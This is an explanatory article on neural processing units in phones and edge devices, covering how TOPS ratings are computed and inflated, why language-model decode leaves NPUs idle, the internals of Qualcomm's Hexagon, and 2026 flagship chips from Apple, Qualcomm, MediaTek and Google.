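# On-device neural processing units in phones, laptops and edge hardware

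## What an NPU is and what it means to run a model on a device

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuitry that runs neural networks quickly and with little power. Phones, laptops, cars, cameras and robots now commonly contain one, usually as part of a larger chip. It helps recognize the owner's face, improve photographs, turn speech into text and, more recently, run small language models. The term is used loosely, and *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) also applies it to accelerators in server systems. The NPU in a phone is much less powerful than those accelerators, runs on a battery and usually has no fan to cool it.

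A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding examples through the network, comparing each output with the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large language model can occupy a data center for weeks. Inference means running the finished model on an input to produce an output, with the weights fixed. NPUs in consumer devices do inference and almost never training.

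On-device inference means that the model runs on the user's own hardware instead of a company's server. A phone's ordinary processor can run a model without the NPU, and it is faster for some of the work.

The CPU is the ordinary processor, which handles general programs full of branches and special cases. The GPU, originally built for graphics, applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once. The NPU is more specialized and does little besides multiply large grids of numbers. In a phone, all three sit on one piece of silicon, called a system on a chip, and read from the same main memory, the DRAM. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of all three on a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024. Working on 8-bit integers, the NPU's matrix unit reached about 16 trillion operations per second and the GPU about 2.5 trillion, while the CPU stayed below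 0.4 trillion. The shared memory matters as much as these speeds, because an NPU with forty times the CPU's arithmetic speed still has to fetch a model's weights from the same DRAM.

### What a TOPS figure counts

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of repeated multiply-accumulates, or MACs. Each MAC multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. An artificial neuron with inputs 2, 3 and 1 and weights 0.5, −1 and 4 needs three MACs, which take the sum from 0 to 1, then to −2, then to 2. By convention, one MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

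Makers state the speed of an NPU in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* gives the formula. If each MAC unit completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, then

TOPS = 2 × number of MAC units × clock rate / 10^12

An NPU with 16,384 MAC units and a clock of 1.5 GHz (1.5 billion cycles per second) therefore has a peak of 2 × 16,384 × 1.5 × 10^9 / 10^12, or about 49 TOPS. The same formula can be used to work out a chip's clock speed from its peak TOPS and number of MAC units. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports that Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a data-center chip for inference, had 65,536 MAC units and a peak of 92 TOPS, which implies a clock of about 0.7 GHz.

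A TOPS figure is the product of two design numbers. It describes how many operations the chip would perform per second if every MAC unit had fresh data on every cycle. According to Qualcomm, makers generally quote it at the peak clock rate, which uses the most power and produces the most heat.

A TOPS rating is also meaningless without its number format. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit integers (INT8) is smaller and uses less energy than one for 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), so the same silicon can usually do more INT8 operations. On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues got 16.15 trillion operations per second from the NPU in INT8 and 7.96 trillion in FP16. Either figure would be an accurate rating if labelled with its format. INT8 is the usual convention for TOPS, but makers don't always say whether they follow it.

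Apple's figures from 2024 show how much a TOPS rating can depend on numerical precision. The company rated the NPU in its M4 chip at 38 TOPS and the one in the previous M3 at 18, which looks like a doubling within seven months. Smith (2024), in *Apple Announces M4 SoC*, noted that Apple had not stated the precision, and thought the new figure was most likely based on INT8 and the old one on a 16-bit format. Tom's Hardware's *Alleged Apple M4 Geekbench scores show incremental improvement in machine learning* doubled the M3's figure to estimate its 8-bit rating, which reduces the M4's lead to about 5 percent. This assumes the M3's engine would run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The developer maderix bypassed Apple's software to time the M4's engine directly and, in *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, called the 38 TOPS figure "technically not wrong" but "deeply misleading".

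Core counts are no better as a guide. Apple advertises 16 cores for the engine in its M1 chip, but Bryngelson (2026) found in *Apple Neural Engine*, a reverse-engineered manual, that Apple's compiler divides the work among 4.

Sparsity inflates figures further. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model's weights fall in a regular pattern, and the maker may count the skipped operations as performed. NVIDIA's figures for the same computer module for robots, the Jetson T5000, vary fourfold, from 2,070 trillion operations per second for sparse 4-bit numbers to 1,035 for dense 4-bit numbers and 517 for dense 8-bit ones.

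A maker can also quote a total for the whole chip. Intel advertises up to 180 "platform TOPS" for Panther Lake, a laptop processor that went on sale in January 2026. StorageReview's *Intel Core Ultra Series 3 Arrives at CES 2026* puts the NPU's share at no more than 50. The GPU and CPU supply the rest.

Even two correctly labelled TOPS figures may be a poor guide to speed in use, because software often leaves much of an NPU idle. Cai and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the NPU of the same phone, a OnePlus 15, with two programs. Qualcomm's own program processed the prompt at 1,464 tokens per second and the open-source llama.cpp at 115, though the phone's TOPS rating was the same in both runs. The open-source program was slower because its code for multiplying matrices used only the NPU's slower vector unit and left the matrix unit idle.

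Figures for TOPS per watt have the same problems. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) warns that, for chips that compute inside their memory, utilization, bit precision and sparsity can each change what such a number means. It is better to report the actual run time on named models, as *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommended, because run time includes the effect of memory.

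### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone types "Tell Anna I'll be ten minutes late." into a phone, and a language model on the phone drafts the message. The model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. This prompt is about nine tokens long. The model writes the message by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far.

First, the weights have to fit in the phone's memory. Developers commonly release language models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a much coarser scale, which takes fewer bits. With 4 bits, there are only 16 possible values, and each group of weights shares a scaling factor. A weight that took two bytes now takes about half a byte. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and in some schemes by a lot. Phones rely on it anyway, and every model Cai and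 colleagues tested had 4-bit weights.

Next, in prefill, the model processes all nine tokens of the prompt in parallel, so each weight the chip fetches from DRAM is used in nine multiply-accumulates. That is still too few to keep an NPU's multipliers busy. If the prompt also included Anna's last few emails, several hundred tokens in all, arithmetic, rather than fetching weights, would limit the speed, and NPUs are good at this kind of work.

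Prefill ends with the first token of the reply, perhaps "Hi". The phone then enters decode, where it generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. The reply "Hi Anna, I'm running about ten minutes late. See you soon!" is about 15 tokens, and each of the 14 after "Hi" needs its own pass through the network. On every pass, the chip reads the weights again and uses each for a single multiply-accumulate, so the multipliers sit idle most of the time while the chip reads weights from memory. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* describes the same waste in data-center GPUs.

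Recomputing everything about the earlier tokens on each pass would make decode even slower, so the phone's software saves two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for each token in each layer of the network. It uses these saved lists, known as the KV cache, to process later tokens. In this example, the cache has nine entries per layer when decode starts and gains one more per layer with each pass, so a long conversation takes up more memory than a short one.

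In the OnePlus 15 test, with 256 tokens in each phase, Qualcomm's program on the NPU processed 1,464 tokens per second in prefill but only 23 in decode. The phone's CPU, running llama.cpp, decoded 56 tokens per second. For a short request like the one to Anna, which is nearly all decode, the CPU would probably finish first despite its far lower TOPS figure.

### From approximate programs to face recognition to language models

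*Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) was an early paper to use the name "neural processing unit". It described hardware for speeding up ordinary software that can tolerate slightly wrong answers, rather than AI applications. A programmer marks a suitable function, such as a filter that finds edges in an image by looking at nine pixels at a time. The compiler records the function's inputs and outputs, trains a tiny neural network to imitate it, and replaces the original code with a call to the NPU, which sits next to the CPU. The design had eight processing engines, each with a multiply-add unit. In simulations of six programs, it made the whole application 2.3 times as fast on average and cut energy use by a factor of three, while output quality fell by up to 9.6 percent. Today's NPUs also trade generality and some precision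 for speed and battery life.

NPUs reached phones in 2017. On September 2 Huawei (2017) presented the Kirin 970, its first phone chip with a dedicated NPU, and advertised that it could process 2,000 images per minute in a recognition test. Ten days later Apple's *The future is here* (2017) introduced the iPhone X, whose A11 chip had a two-core "neural engine" that could perform up to 600 billion operations per second, or 0.6 TOPS. Apple used the engine for Face ID and for Animoji, cartoon heads that copy the user's expressions. Face ID projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the owner's face and uses neural networks to check the resulting image for a match. Smith reports that by 2024 Apple was presenting the M4's engine as 60 times as fast as the A11's, but the comparison is loose because Apple's 2017 announcement gave no number format.

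NPUs suit vision networks, which mostly perform convolutions. A convolution slides one small grid of weights across the whole image, so the chip uses each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. On a typical convolution, Bryngelson measured Apple's Neural Engine at 3.8 times the speed of the GPU on the same M1-generation chip and about 9 times its energy efficiency. Apple has put the engine into every phone chip since the A11 and every Mac chip since the M1.

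Language model decode is nearly the opposite of the NPU's earlier workloads, because it uses each weight only once before moving to the next. Bryngelson found that the GPU outperformed the NPU on decode. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) reports that phone NPUs often sit idle while a conventional language model runs. It proposes using a diffusion language model instead, which works on a block of tokens in parallel and so gives the NPU the large matrix multiplications it handles well.

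### Why makers run models on the device, and what it costs them

The reasons for running models on a device have changed little since 2017, when Huawei listed latency, stability and privacy as the weak points of cloud AI. Cai and colleagues give lower delay, stronger privacy and offline use as the case for language models on phones. Some features would be impractical without on-device processing. Face unlock that relied on a server, for example, would fail wherever the phone had no signal. Apple stressed from the start that Face ID does all its processing on the phone to protect the user's privacy.

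Local inference helps privacy by removing one reason to send data off the device, but it doesn't stop an app from uploading the same photograph or message for some other purpose.

Providers have a clear financial incentive to run models on the phone, because the customer buys the chip and pays to charge the battery. If the model runs on a server instead, the provider pays for the hardware and electricity used by every request. Neither Huawei's announcement nor Apple's gave these savings as a reason.

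In exchange, makers accept a much smaller model. The largest model that Cai and colleagues tested on phones had 7 billion parameters, while servers run models with hundreds of billions. It generated at most 17 tokens per second, on phones with 16 GB of DRAM, which is more than many phones have. Battery and heat also limit what the device can run, and makers can't replace an NPU after the sale as they could a server. Developers have to work with software that differs between chip vendors and supports only some of the operations a model may need. The company that supplied the model no longer sees the requests unless the device reports them.

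For these reasons, makers did not plan to move everything onto the phone. In the speech that introduced the Kirin 970, Huawei's Richard Yu said, "Mobile AI = On-Device AI + Cloud AI."

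## How a neural network layer runs inside an NPU

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers of nearly the same design. The six small models in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), have 24 to 40 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Most of the arithmetic in both parts consists of multiplying pairs of grids of numbers. Usually one grid holds weights and the other holds activations, the numbers that represent the tokens at that point in the network.

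Qualcomm's Hexagon is the best-documented phone NPU in open research, though some of that documentation comes from reverse engineering. Qualcomm doesn't publish the instructions for Hexagon's matrix unit. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out the 16-bit instructions from Qualcomm's compiled libraries.

### The parts of Hexagon

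Hexagon's scalar threads run ordinary control code and assign work. Its vector units (HVX) apply one instruction to 1,024 bits at a time, or sixty-four 16-bit numbers. The matrix unit (HMX) multiplies small square matrices. All of them use an 8 MB scratchpad memory, which Qualcomm calls VTCM. A direct memory access (DMA) engine copies blocks of data between DRAM and the scratchpad while the other units keep working.

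Yang and colleagues list four vector units for the NPU in the 2022 Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and six for the one in the 2024 Snapdragon 8 Elite. Both have one matrix unit and an 8 MB scratchpad. For the 2025 chip, Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists 12 scalar units, 8 vector units and 1 accelerator. Qualcomm has doubled the number of vector units in three years, but the matrix unit still often has to wait for them.

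### From DRAM to the matrix unit and back

In a model that represents each token as 2,048 numbers and expands them to 8,192 inside the feed-forward block, the block's first weight matrix has 2,048 × 8,192, or about 16.8 million, weights. At 4 bits each, these weights would fill the scratchpad, and the block has three such matrices, so the software cuts each matrix into tiles. Hao and colleagues found that a tile of 16-bit numbers is a 32 × 32 grid, which takes up 2 KB, so this matrix has 16,384 tiles.

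The DMA engine first copies a batch of 4-bit weights into the scratchpad. The matrix unit can't use them yet, because each group of 32 weights has its own scaling factor and the matrix unit has no circuitry to apply it. The vector units expand the weights to 16 bits and write them to another part of the scratchpad, the only memory the matrix unit can read. Hao and colleagues speed up this step with a 16-entry lookup table that converts each 4-bit code directly to a 16-bit number.

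The matrix unit then takes one tile of activations and one of weights, multiplies them, and adds the result to an internal accumulator. Each pair of tiles needs 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768, multiply-accumulates. After 64 pairs, the accumulator holds a finished output tile, which goes back to the scratchpad. The vector units then apply the activation function, a simple formula, to each number. The matrix unit can multiply the result directly by the next weight matrix, so only the output of the whole block has to return to DRAM.

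Software doesn't always keep those intermediate results on the chip. In *Tandem*, a paper on a system for running phone agents on Hexagon, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that llama.cpp wrote two temporary products to DRAM in every feed-forward block and then read them back. Merging the steps cut memory traffic by 66 MB per layer for a batch of 448 tokens.

The matrix unit also requires numbers in an unusual order, with every two rows interleaved. Developers can rearrange weights in advance, so this adds no work at run time. When both grids are activations, however, the rearranging has to happen at run time, and it is slow. Yang and colleagues tested a form of linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. The vector units had to rearrange one grid before every multiplication, and the matrix unit was busy less than 4 percent of the time.

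Ordinary attention is also a poor fit for an NPU. The matrix unit computes a score for each pair of tokens, the vector units turn the scores into proportions that add up to one (softmax), and the matrix unit uses the proportions to take a weighted average. For 1,024 tokens on the Snapdragon 8 Elite, Yang and colleagues measured 2.76 milliseconds for the whole operation, of which softmax took 1.87 and the matrix multiplications took 0.28. Softmax needs an exponential for every score. The vector units have no instruction for exponentials, so they approximate each one with a polynomial that takes six multiplications and six additions, while the matrix unit sits idle.

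Hao and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a 64 KB lookup table in the scratchpad, which made softmax up to 2.2 times as fast. If softmax were 2.2 times as fast in Yang and colleagues' measurement, it would still take about three times as long as the matrix work.

### Loading one tile while computing another

If the vector or matrix unit had to wait for each tile to arrive, it would be idle much of the time. Double buffering avoids this by using two areas of scratchpad, usually called ping and pong. The DMA engine fills one area while a compute unit works on the other, then the two switch areas.

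Absar, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Hexagon-MLIR*, an account by Qualcomm engineers of their open-source compiler, give an example with 1,048,576 numbers. The compiler splits them into four tiles of 262,144 numbers, or 1 MB each, and applies an activation function to each tile. Suppose that loading a tile takes 20 microseconds and computing it takes 30, and ignore the time for writing results back:

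| Time (microseconds) | DMA engine | Vector units |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | loads tile 1 into ping | idle |
| 20–50 | loads tile 2 into pong | compute tile 1 in ping |
| 50–80 | loads tile 3 into ping | compute tile 2 in pong |
| 80–110 | loads tile 4 into pong | compute tile 3 in ping |
| 110–140 | idle | compute tile 4 in pong |

Double buffering cuts the job from 200 microseconds to 140. With many tiles, the time per tile falls from the sum of the loading and computing times to the longer of the two. Double buffering can therefore at most halve the total time, when loading and computing take equally long, and it saves almost nothing when one takes much longer than the other.

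*EStream* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for mixture-of-experts models, extends the same idea by keeping three of Hexagon's units busy at once. While the matrix unit multiplies one tile, the DMA engine fetches weights for the tile two steps ahead. The vector units expand the weights for the next tile and apply the activation function to results from two steps earlier. This takes two buffers for compressed weights, two for expanded weights and four for outputs, all in the scratchpad.

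### What the scratchpad saves and what it costs

A CPU uses caches instead of scratchpad memory. A cache is also small, fast memory, but the hardware controls what is kept in it. On every access, the hardware compares the requested address with labels on the stored data. If the data is missing, the hardware fetches it from DRAM and discards other data to make room. Scratchpad memory doesn't need the circuits for these steps, so each access uses less energy. Software can also keep exactly the data it will need again in the scratchpad, which avoids DRAM accesses that use far more energy than on-chip reads.

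A cache is most useful when a program's next memory access is hard to predict, but the order of accesses in a neural network is mostly known before it runs. A cache helps even less during decode, because the weights are far too large to stay on the chip from one token to the next. In *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, Li, Qi and Chen (2026) suggest this is a likely reason Hexagon did the main decode multiplications faster than the CPU in their tests.

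The drawback is more work for the programmer or compiler, which has to start every transfer, wait for it to finish and make all the buffers fit in the scratchpad. For example, Chen, Ni and colleagues had to compute two matrices in a single job to merge the steps of the feed-forward block. Separate jobs would have needed four output buffers, which would have overflowed the scratchpad at 448 tokens.

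The DMA engine is fast only for large, regular blocks. Hao and colleagues measured 60 GB per second through it, compared with 26 GB per second through the vector units' ordinary path. Scattered reads are harder. *HexVIO* (2026), which describes a camera-based motion-tracking system, notes that Hexagon's instruction for gathering scattered values works only on the scratchpad, so the software must first copy in everything it might sample.

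Chen, Ni and colleagues found a subtle bug when they used direct memory access (DMA) to write data that another step read through the NPU's cache. The cache still held old values, so the program could save the wrong layer's state until they added code to clear the cache.

### Why decode leaves the matrix unit idle

The example matrix shows the difference between prefill and decode. With scaling factors included, its weights take up 9.4 MB. Hao and colleagues measured about 12 trillion operations per second from the matrix unit of a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, with all data already in the scratchpad. Together with their DMA speed, this gives rough minimum times:

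| | Prefill, 256 tokens | Decode, 1 token |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights | 157 microseconds | 157 microseconds |
| Multiplying on the matrix unit | 714 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| Useful rows in each activation tile | 32 of 32 | 1 of 32 |

In prefill, the multiplication takes more than four times as long as the fetch, so double buffering can hide the fetch and keep the matrix unit busy, provided the vector units keep up. In decode, there is only one row of activations, but the matrix unit still processes full tiles, so 31 of the 32 rows are padding. It still finishes well before the next weights arrive, and its useful work amounts to about 3 of the 157 microseconds.

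The vector units are much slower than the matrix unit, but decode needs hardly any more speed than they provide. Hao and colleagues got 33 billion operations per second from one vector thread, less than a three-hundredth of the matrix unit's speed. Six such threads would need about 170 microseconds for this matrix, close to the time it takes to fetch it. The vector units have to unpack the 4-bit weights anyway, so there is little to gain from then sending them to the matrix unit. *Tandem* uses the vector units to do the multiplication for up to five tokens at a time, or eight with 6-bit weights, and the matrix unit for more.

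Hao and colleagues used the idle rows to generate several answers to the same question at once, then chose the best. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems than a 3-billion-parameter model answering once. Each extra answer adds some work outside the matrix unit. With 16 answers at a time, scoring every possible next token, which runs on the CPU, took about half the total time.

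### The fixed-shape problem

Apps usually reach Hexagon through Qualcomm's software, QNN, which runs a model as a graph. A graph is a list of operators with a fixed size for every input and output. Compiling one can take several seconds, so developers do it in advance. Fixed sizes make it easier to plan tiles and transfers beforehand, but prompts vary in length, so the software cuts a prompt into chunks of, say, 256 tokens and pads the last one. A 300-token prompt takes two chunks, and 212 of their 512 positions hold padding.

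The mismatch is worse during decode, because each pass has only one new token. In *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reusing the 256-token graph and padding the other 255 positions made decode up to 8 times slower. Unloading that graph and loading a one-token graph took 29 percent of decoding time in tasks with about 1,000 tokens of context. Keeping both graphs loaded avoids this delay, but they judged that phones lack the memory to do so.

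Padding makes sense only for answers of a word or two, because it slows every token, while swapping adds a delay just once per reply. If a normal decode pass takes 50 milliseconds and a padded one takes 400, a one-second swap saves time overall by the third token.

Chen, Xu and colleagues' remedy is to switch the model to its decode version gradually. They split the model into blocks of layers, and while the NPU processes the prompt in the early blocks, the phone loads the decode version of a later one. A block that has already switched processes the rest of the prompt in several smaller pieces, which gives the same result. This cut the time per token from 57 to 48 milliseconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 72 to 70 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

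Zhang and colleagues attribute fixed shapes to the software, while others treat them as a property of mobile NPUs. The evidence favors Zhang and colleagues' view. Hexagon's scalar threads can calculate sizes and addresses while a model runs, and *EStream* uses them to pass a different number of tokens through the same compiled feed-forward block on each call, without padding. Hao and colleagues avoid fixed graphs by bypassing QNN. Both systems run on ordinary phones, though the hardware does fix the tile height at 32 rows.

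### How the CPU calls the NPU

An app runs on the CPU and has to call the NPU for each piece of work. On Qualcomm chips it does this through FastRPC, which lets a program on one processor run a function on another. The CPU and NPU share DRAM, so the CPU can pass the address of a buffer instead of copying its contents. But they don't fully share their caches, so on Snapdragon chips the NPU can read an outdated copy of data the CPU has just written. Hao and colleagues clear the NPU's cache manually to prevent this.

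These calls take little time in prefill, where each one starts a large computation. Li and colleagues found that in decode, communication took 10 to 13 percent of the NPU's running time on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. For small operators such as normalization, which rescales a token's numbers, the whole call took 8 to 22 times as long as the computation. They timed operators one by one, so their figures probably overstate the overhead in normal use. The version of llama.cpp in *Tandem* sends operators to a queue in batches, and Hao and colleagues keep a thread on the NPU that constantly checks shared memory for new requests.

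Each connection to the NPU, called a session, can also reach only a limited amount of memory. llama.cpp's *Hexagon backend developer details* puts the limit at about 3.5 GB and describes splitting a 20-billion-parameter model across four sessions to get around it. The Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 brief lists 64-bit memory virtualization, which may ease the limit.

An open session can drain the battery even when the model is idle. To avoid delays, the software places "power votes" that keep the NPU and memory at full speed until the session ends. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone with its screen off, Chen, Ni and colleagues measured 0.25 watts without the model and 0.76 watts with it loaded but idle. Over five minutes, the difference uses as much energy as 12 to 15 requests to their agent. Unloading the model stops the drain but adds a 9-second wait to the next task. The team instead withdraws the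 votes after three idle seconds and leaves the weights in DRAM. This reduced standby power to 0.22 watts, and the NPU needs only 2 to 4 milliseconds to return to full speed.

### The September 2026 redesign

In September 2026 Qualcomm described a new Hexagon for its next premium phone chip. According to Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026), the main changes are a new unit called the Element Accelerator and 50 percent more shared memory.

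The Element Accelerator sits beside the scalar, vector and matrix units and speeds up transformer operations, though Qualcomm doesn't list which ones. The name suggests element-by-element steps, such as softmax and activation functions, that the vector units now handle. If so, it would reduce the time the matrix unit sits idle during attention. Qualcomm reports up to 50 percent faster prefill for models with 4-bit weights. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Talks Next-Gen Oryon CPU, Adreno GPU, and Hexagon NPU* identifies the baseline as the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. The speedup would be consistent with that role, but Qualcomm gives no separate figure for the new unit.

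The larger memory reduces DRAM accesses. It has room for larger tiles and more buffers, and lets more intermediate results stay on the chip, which should help prefill. ServeTheHome notes that Qualcomm hasn't disclosed the capacity, but if the increase applies to an 8 MB scratchpad, the new one holds 12 MB.

Qualcomm also says the extra memory speeds up token generation, which is harder to believe. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Tandem* reads 2.9 GB of weights for every token, and another 4 MB of scratchpad would hold about 0.14% of them. The same 4 MB would hold the model's KV cache for 128 tokens, while ServeTheHome reports that the new NPU supports contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. Token generation has more to gain from the mixture-of-experts models that Qualcomm is promoting for the chip, because they use only about 3 billion of their 30 billion parameters for each token.

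## The AI hardware in phone chips

Apple and Qualcomm announced new flagship phone chips in September 2026. Apple gave its A20 Pro a second NPU. Qualcomm put its redesigned Hexagon NPU into two chips, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and the more powerful Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6. Both companies also strengthened the AI circuitry in their GPUs.

Qualcomm and MediaTek sell chips to many phone makers, while Google, Samsung and Huawei design their own, called Tensor, Exynos and Kirin. The table compares the NPUs in the two newest Apple and Qualcomm flagships with those in two chips from 2025.

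| Chip | Announced | NPU compute units | Number formats | Peak TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A20 Pro | September 2026 | 2 engines, 32 cores in total | include FP8 | not disclosed |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 | September 2026 | 12 scalar, 8 vector, 1 tensor, 1 Element Accelerator | INT2 to FP16 | percentage gains only |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | 2025 | 12 scalar, 8 vector, 1 accelerator | INT2, INT4, INT8, INT16, FP8, FP16 | not disclosed |
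| MediaTek Dimensity 9500 | 2025 | 2 NPUs | include FP8 and small integers | 100 |

### Apple's two Neural Engines

The A20 Pro has two 16-core Neural Engines, where the A19 Pro had one. Apple (2026) says the new chip has double the AI processing power but gives no TOPS figure. MacRumors' *What M6 Tells Us About A20* (2026) puts the single engine in each of the previous three generations at about 35 TOPS, so the pair would reach about 70 TOPS if Apple's doubling claim refers to the same peak rate.

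Apps may get less than that. Apple's M6, a chip for Macs, also has two 16-core engines, and MacRumors reports that Apple's system software can use both at once for up to twice the peak performance. A model runs faster this way only if the software can divide its work between the engines. Otherwise, the second engine can speed up only other tasks.

Apple's Neural Engines and GPU accelerators now support 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), according to *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026). INT8 offers 256 evenly spaced values, so a few very large activations force wide gaps between them. If the largest activation is 100, the values are about 0.8 apart, and anything smaller than about 0.4 rounds to zero. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and further apart elsewhere. It can therefore represent both small and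 large activations, and it uses half the memory of FP16. Apple is late to this format. According to Triggs, Qualcomm's 2025 NPU already supported FP8, and MediaTek's NPUs have supported it for a couple of generations.

Apple's most distinctive choice this year was to stop stacking DRAM on top of the processor, where it blocked heat from escaping in earlier iPhone chips. TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* (2026) explains that the A20 Pro's memory sits beside the processor, which can then connect directly to the phone's vapor chamber, a flat sealed container of fluid that spreads heat. Apple advertises up to 40 percent more sustained performance than in the previous generation. It doesn't give a separate figure for AI, but long jobs, such as processing a large photo collection, should benefit more than a single short request.

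TechSpot reports that Apple didn't disclose detailed clock speeds or cache sizes. Notebookcheck reports that Apple also didn't disclose the width of the memory connection, which would help explain the chip's 50 percent gain in memory bandwidth. Without the clock speed and the number of MAC units, nobody outside Apple can calculate the engines' peak TOPS.

### Qualcomm's two versions of Hexagon

Qualcomm's *The world's most advanced on-device Personal AI capabilities* (2026) lists both Gen 6 chips among the products from its September 22–24 launch event. In *Qualcomm splits flagship strategy in two*, Peddie (2026) says the new Hexagon has 12 scalar units, 8 vector units and 1 tensor unit, the same as the 2025 chip. The only new kind of unit is the Element Accelerator, which La Rocco describes in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6* as a unit for element-wise operations.

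Qualcomm's promised gain of up to 50 percent in prefill must therefore come from the Element Accelerator, the memory, the clock speed or improvements within each unit, rather than from a larger number of the old units. Mehta (2026), in *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device*, warns against reading the figure as a general 50 percent increase in AI performance.

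Only the Extreme has the larger shared memory. Triggs (2026), in *I compared Qualcomm's new Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 chips*, reports Qualcomm's claim that this memory lets the Extreme run mixture-of-experts models with over 30 billion parameters, which the regular chip can't. This explanation seems incomplete, because a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight, so a few more megabytes on the chip can't determine whether it fits in the phone. The extra memory could make such a model faster, since a system like *EStream* needs room for eight buffers. The regular chip may be too slow with these models for Qualcomm to support them. Simons (2026), in *Qualcomm will announce AI companion chip for Android phones at MWC*, points out that Qualcomm hasn't said how many tokens per second the Extreme generates with one.

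Qualcomm has also become less willing to rate its phone NPUs in TOPS. *Qualcomm Says It Will "Bring AI Everywhere" with Its Latest Snapdragon Chips* notes that the company gave no figure for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, though it advertised 80 TOPS for the NPU in its new laptop chips. For the Gen 6, Qualcomm again described the improvements in percentages.

### MediaTek and Google

*Mobile SoC battle for 2026 centers on NPUs* (Liu, 2026) reports that the biggest changes in MediaTek's new flagship, the Dimensity 9600 Pro, are in the NPU, as they are in the A20 Pro. Its predecessor, the Dimensity 9500, already had two NPUs, and TechInsights' *Dimensity 9500 Debuts Arm C1 Cores and Dual-NPU* (2025) gives that chip's AI performance as 100 TOPS. That is nearly three times MacRumors' figure for the iPhone chips of the time, though the two figures may be based on different number formats.

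The Dimensity 9500 stands out for what MediaTek calls a "Super Efficient CIM-based NPU", where CIM stands for compute-in-memory. An ordinary NPU moves weights from the scratchpad to separate multipliers. A compute-in-memory design does the multiply-accumulates inside the memory array or right next to it, which saves most of the energy spent on moving data around the chip. MediaTek's wording suggests that this NPU handles light jobs that run for hours. It helps less with a large language model, whose weights still have to come from DRAM.

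Google calls the NPU in its phones a TPU, the name it also uses for its data-center chips. According to Triggs's article on the A20 Pro, Google doesn't disclose which number formats the Tensor G6's TPU supports. This makes it hard to predict how much a model would gain from quantization on a Pixel phone. A model with 4-bit weights takes up less memory on any chip, but if the hardware has to expand the weights to 8 or 16 bits before multiplying, the arithmetic is no faster.

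### AI units in the GPU

Phone GPUs could always run neural networks on their graphics circuits, but chip designers are now adding units that do only matrix arithmetic. Qualcomm announced its version, the Adreno Matrix Core, on September 2, 2026, and only the Extreme has it. Peddie reports that Qualcomm compares the Matrix Core to the Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's GPUs. Six days later Arm, which licenses processor designs to chipmakers, introduced the Mali G2-Ultra NX, a GPU with a built-in neural accelerator.

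Both companies want these units mainly for games. In super-resolution, the GPU draws a small image and a neural network enlarges it. At half the width and half the height, the GPU has only a quarter of the pixels to calculate. In frame generation, a network creates extra frames between the ones the GPU has drawn. *모바일 SoC, AI 처리 중심 NPU→GPU로 확장* (권, 2026) reports that Arm's design can raise a game from 30 frames per second to 60, so the network supplies every second frame.

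Doing this work in the GPU makes sense because the image is already there. At 60 frames per second, the phone has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, and sending the image to the NPU and back would use part of that time. The network also doesn't need an especially powerful accelerator. Arm estimates the Mali unit's AI performance at roughly 10 to 20 TOPS, according to 권.

Players will see no benefit until game developers add support. Triggs lists several games whose makers plan to use Qualcomm's version, including *Diablo Immortal* and *War Thunder Mobile*, but found no dates. The Matrix Cores can also take over matrix work from the CPU and NPU.

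9to5Mac reports that the new GPU accelerators in Apple's A20 Pro double the speed of FP8 arithmetic, and that Apple intends them for advanced work such as running other companies' language models. 권 considers GPUs a good fit for language models and image generation because they are flexible and highly parallel and have high memory bandwidth. However, a phone's GPU and NPU share the same DRAM, so the GPU has a bandwidth advantage only if it can use more of the shared bandwidth than the NPU can.

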